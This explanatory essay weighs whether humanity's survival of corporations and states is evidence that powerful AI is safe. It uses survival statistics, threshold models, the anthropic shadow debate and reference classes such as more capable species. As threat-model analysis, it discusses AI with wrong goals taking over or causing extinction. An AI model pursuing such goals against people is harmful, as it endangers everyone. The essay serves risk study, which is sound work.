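Institutions have plausibly been able to end humanity only since nuclear weapons appeared, about 80 years ago. Chartered companies have existed for more than 400 years, but their early history is weak evidence of safety because the East India Company could not have ended humanity however badly it behaved. At a 1 percent annual risk, humanity would have a 45 percent chance of surviving 80 years, but would be very unlikely to survive 400. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent were equally likely should now give the higher one about a one in three chance. If the danger had been real for 400 years, they should give the higher risk about a 3 percent chance.

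The relevant record may be even shorter than 80 years. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. If a nuclear war would not have done that, the record contains few or no years of real exposure to extinction. Private companies have never had nuclear arsenals, so their record may contain none. This also weakens the argument that there have been a great many corporations, since a million firms with no means of causing extinction provide no more evidence than one.

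Longer records can support much stronger conclusions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, humans would have had about a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. By the same 10 percent standard, 80 years of survival excludes only annual risks above about 2.8 percent.

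The record is least informative about risks that grow. Suppose the risk has doubled every ten years and has now reached 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving the past 80 years would have been about 86 percent, because most of those years were fairly safe. But if the doubling continued, the next ten years would be about as dangerous as the past 80 put together.

### A threshold of power

The argument about AI concerns how capable a system is more than how long it has existed, so a fixed yearly risk is a poor model of it. Suppose instead that there are three possibilities: all strong optimizers with the wrong goals are fatal, only those above some threshold of power are, or none are. Someone with no opinion might give each a probability of one third. The probability that a powerful enough AI system with the wrong goals would be fatal is then two thirds.

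Before considering the record of companies and states, one could give equal probability to three hypotheses: that all strong optimizers are fatal, that only those above some threshold are, and that none are. If companies and states are strong optimizers but below any threshold, humanity's survival rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two equally likely. The probability that some strong optimizers are fatal then falls from two thirds to one half. It falls no further because humanity would have survived companies and states under either remaining hypothesis.

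The result depends on the starting weights. If someone gives the threshold view a weight of b and the harmless view a weight of c, the probability of danger after survival is b/(b + c). It also depends on how close institutions have come to the threshold. Let t be the chance that, if there is a threshold, it is low enough that institutions would already have crossed it. Some versions of the threshold view then predict that we should be dead, and the probability of danger becomes

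(1 − t)b / ((1 − t)b + c)

The table shows three people with different starting weights, listed in the order always fatal, fatal above a threshold, never fatal.

| Starting weights | Danger before | After, t = 0 | After, t = 0.5 | After, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 90% | 75% | 60% | 23% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 5% |

So survival is strong evidence of safety only for people who think institutions have already come close to a fatal level of power. Someone who thinks AI could become far more powerful than any institution should set t near zero and learn much less from survival.

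A simple model divides power into ten steps and starts with even odds that one of them is fatal to humanity, each being equally likely to be the fatal one. If the largest states have reached the third step and humanity has survived, the probability that a fatal step exists falls from 50 to 41 percent. But survival so far is not direct evidence about the seven higher steps. The probability that the fourth step is fatal rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 17, because ruling out the first three steps makes each remaining possibility more likely.

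However, real ability doesn't fall on a single scale. Corporations have some of the abilities that Arbital describes as relevant and lack others, such as speed of thought. Their record suggests only that the abilities they have are not enough to cause disaster, at least under the conditions that have existed so far.

The calculation also assumes that if every strong optimizer were fatal, we would be dead by now. If "fatal" meant a 1 percent risk each year for 80 years, survival would reduce the probability of danger only to 59 percent. Survival gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks institutions are too weak or disorganized to count as strong optimizers.

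### Whether survivors can use their own survival

If an institution had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so every historian who looks back will find that humanity survived. The reasoning above treats survival as ordinary evidence and does not account for this. The nuclear incidents of 1962 and 1983 raised the same worry.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known version of this objection. ("Anthropic" here means relating to the existence of observers.) In its example, a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Of 100 planets with these odds, people survive on the 50 without an eruption and on five of the 50 with one. Only five of the 55 planets with survivors, or one in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an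 eruption is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

The gap gets larger as the eruptions get deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone. They wrote mainly about natural hazards, which scientists can sometimes study in other ways, such as by counting asteroids instead of relying on craters. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the risk of cosmic disasters using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Nobody has a comparable check for institutions, because we know of no other civilization with companies and governments.

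If the objection is right, our survival is not evidence against the view that all strong optimizers are fatal. The probability of danger in the equal-weights example would then stay at two thirds.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the objection leaves out half the evidence. Survivors of frequent eruptions will find unusually few eruptions in their past, but if eruptions were frequent and deadly, there would probably be no survivors. People's existence is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare.

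Both effects can be calculated. Suppose a planet's people have survived 11 periods of a million years each and find exactly one eruption in their records. They know that each eruption has a nine in ten chance of killing everyone, and they want to work out whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

| | Chance if the risk is 1 in 2 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 11 | Which the evidence favors |
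|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Low risk, 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | High risk, 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | Low risk, 72 to 1 |

Taking all the evidence together, the frequency of eruptions in the record is a good guide to the true frequency. The record seems to make eruptions look too rare only if one looks at the middle row alone. Ćirković and colleagues' formula for a series of possible disasters seems to agree, since it favors the rate that matches the number observed, however deadly the disasters are.

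A defender of the objection could reply that survivors aren't entitled to use the top row, because they could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers with an imaginary Martian called Jill, whose planet has no such disasters. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so nobody would object to her treating its survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, has access to the same facts about its history. The only other relevant thing he knows is that he is Jack, which isn't evidence about volcanoes, so he and Jill should reach the same conclusion.

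Survivorship bias can still be a problem when someone selects the survivors. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet. It would be strong evidence if he had chosen the ten at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) similarly argues that observer selection is just one example of a general selection problem that statisticians already have methods to handle.

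*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random person from the world that actually exists. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat worlds with more people as more likely to be yours. In the paper's example, human nature and politics make a cold war either 99 percent or 10 percent likely to cause extinction, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Both rules imply that people who find themselves alive after a cold war should give the more dangerous possibility a probability of 1.1 percent.

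They agree partly because the example assumes that every surviving world has the same total population. If a safer world would also have a much longer future with many more people, the self-sampling assumption counts against that world, because you would be less likely to find yourself so early in its history. This is the "doomsday argument", and many people find it hard to believe. The rules for reasoning from one's own existence remain in dispute. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) shows that a woman who knows only that she exists can be almost certain under one rule that our galaxy has many planets with life, but learns little under another about how easily life begins.

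Thomas's reply still seems strong enough to support the modest conclusions above. He compares a history without disasters to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably close to zero, but probably higher than the observed frequency of zero. The actual record, however, covers eighty years, which is a much shorter run than 1,000 tosses.

### Institutions, inventions or species

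The record of institutions also may not be the right one to use for AI. The reference class problem arises because an event can belong to many categories, each of which may give it a different probability. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this affects most theories of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. The arrival of superhuman AI is a single case. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can't solve the problem for a single case, though they can reduce it when someone makes many predictions at once.

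In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected figures for several categories that AI might belong to. The table gives his estimates for the first 50 years, with averages weighted by how informative he finds each figure.

| Category | What he measured | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
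| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–59% | 2.3% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% |

He gives no extinction figure for governments and corporations. He considered basing one on the minority languages expected to disappear, but decided that their loss mostly reflects people joining larger societies, not dying out. His figures therefore suggest that institutions are a precedent for losing control of resources, which he considers much more likely than extinction. Even those figures are hard to interpret. People own companies and elect governments, so it is unclear which resources an institution has taken from anyone.

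Estimates of the extinction risk from inventions depend heavily on how one counts past inventions. If n threatening inventions have all failed to cause extinction, Freitas-Groff's method gives the next one a probability of 1/(2n + 2). His calculation for the first ten years groups past inventions into ten broad categories, which gives 4.5 percent, more than eight times the 0.5 percent he would get by counting about 90 inventions separately. He thinks this method probably overestimates the risk, because it starts from an even chance of extinction.

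Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to more capable species, because people already use that comparison when they argue that humans might end up like gorillas. About half of very large animal species died out around the time humans spread across the world. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no widespread extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the harm among all eight gives about 6 percent each, and dividing it among some 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent. He mentions Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. This fits the idea of a threshold better than the idea that any advantage in intelligence is fatal.

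*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the whole approach, arguing that extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past to estimate from historical frequencies, so forecasters choose which past cases to compare it with by intuition. Nobody can learn from extinct animals whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters disagree enough to support this criticism. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views, the worried participants gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12 percent.

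Some people object that forecasting from such categories ends in "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that the categories at least show which comparisons a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate. They don't show which comparison is best. A better test is whether the causes of past outcomes are also present in the new case. Large animals died out because humans could hunt them and take their land, and didn't need to bargain with them for anything. Inventions have mostly done harm only when somebody used them. Institutions have needed people at every level, faced rivals of similar ability, and moved slowly enough for others to respond.

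AI currently depends on people for electricity, chips and most physical work, as companies do. Like earlier inventions, much of it does nothing until someone gives it a task, though agents can now work for a long time without supervision. If AI systems ran their own supply chains and could act faster than people could respond, the comparison with companies would be mostly unjustified, however long companies had existed without destroying humanity.

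People who are unsure which comparison is right should average the estimates from each, weighted by how likely they think each comparison is to be right. Suppose a comparison with institutions implies a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, and a comparison with species implies 10 percent. Someone who gives the first 80 percent weight and the second 20 percent should put the overall chance at about 2.1 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the comparison with species, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.
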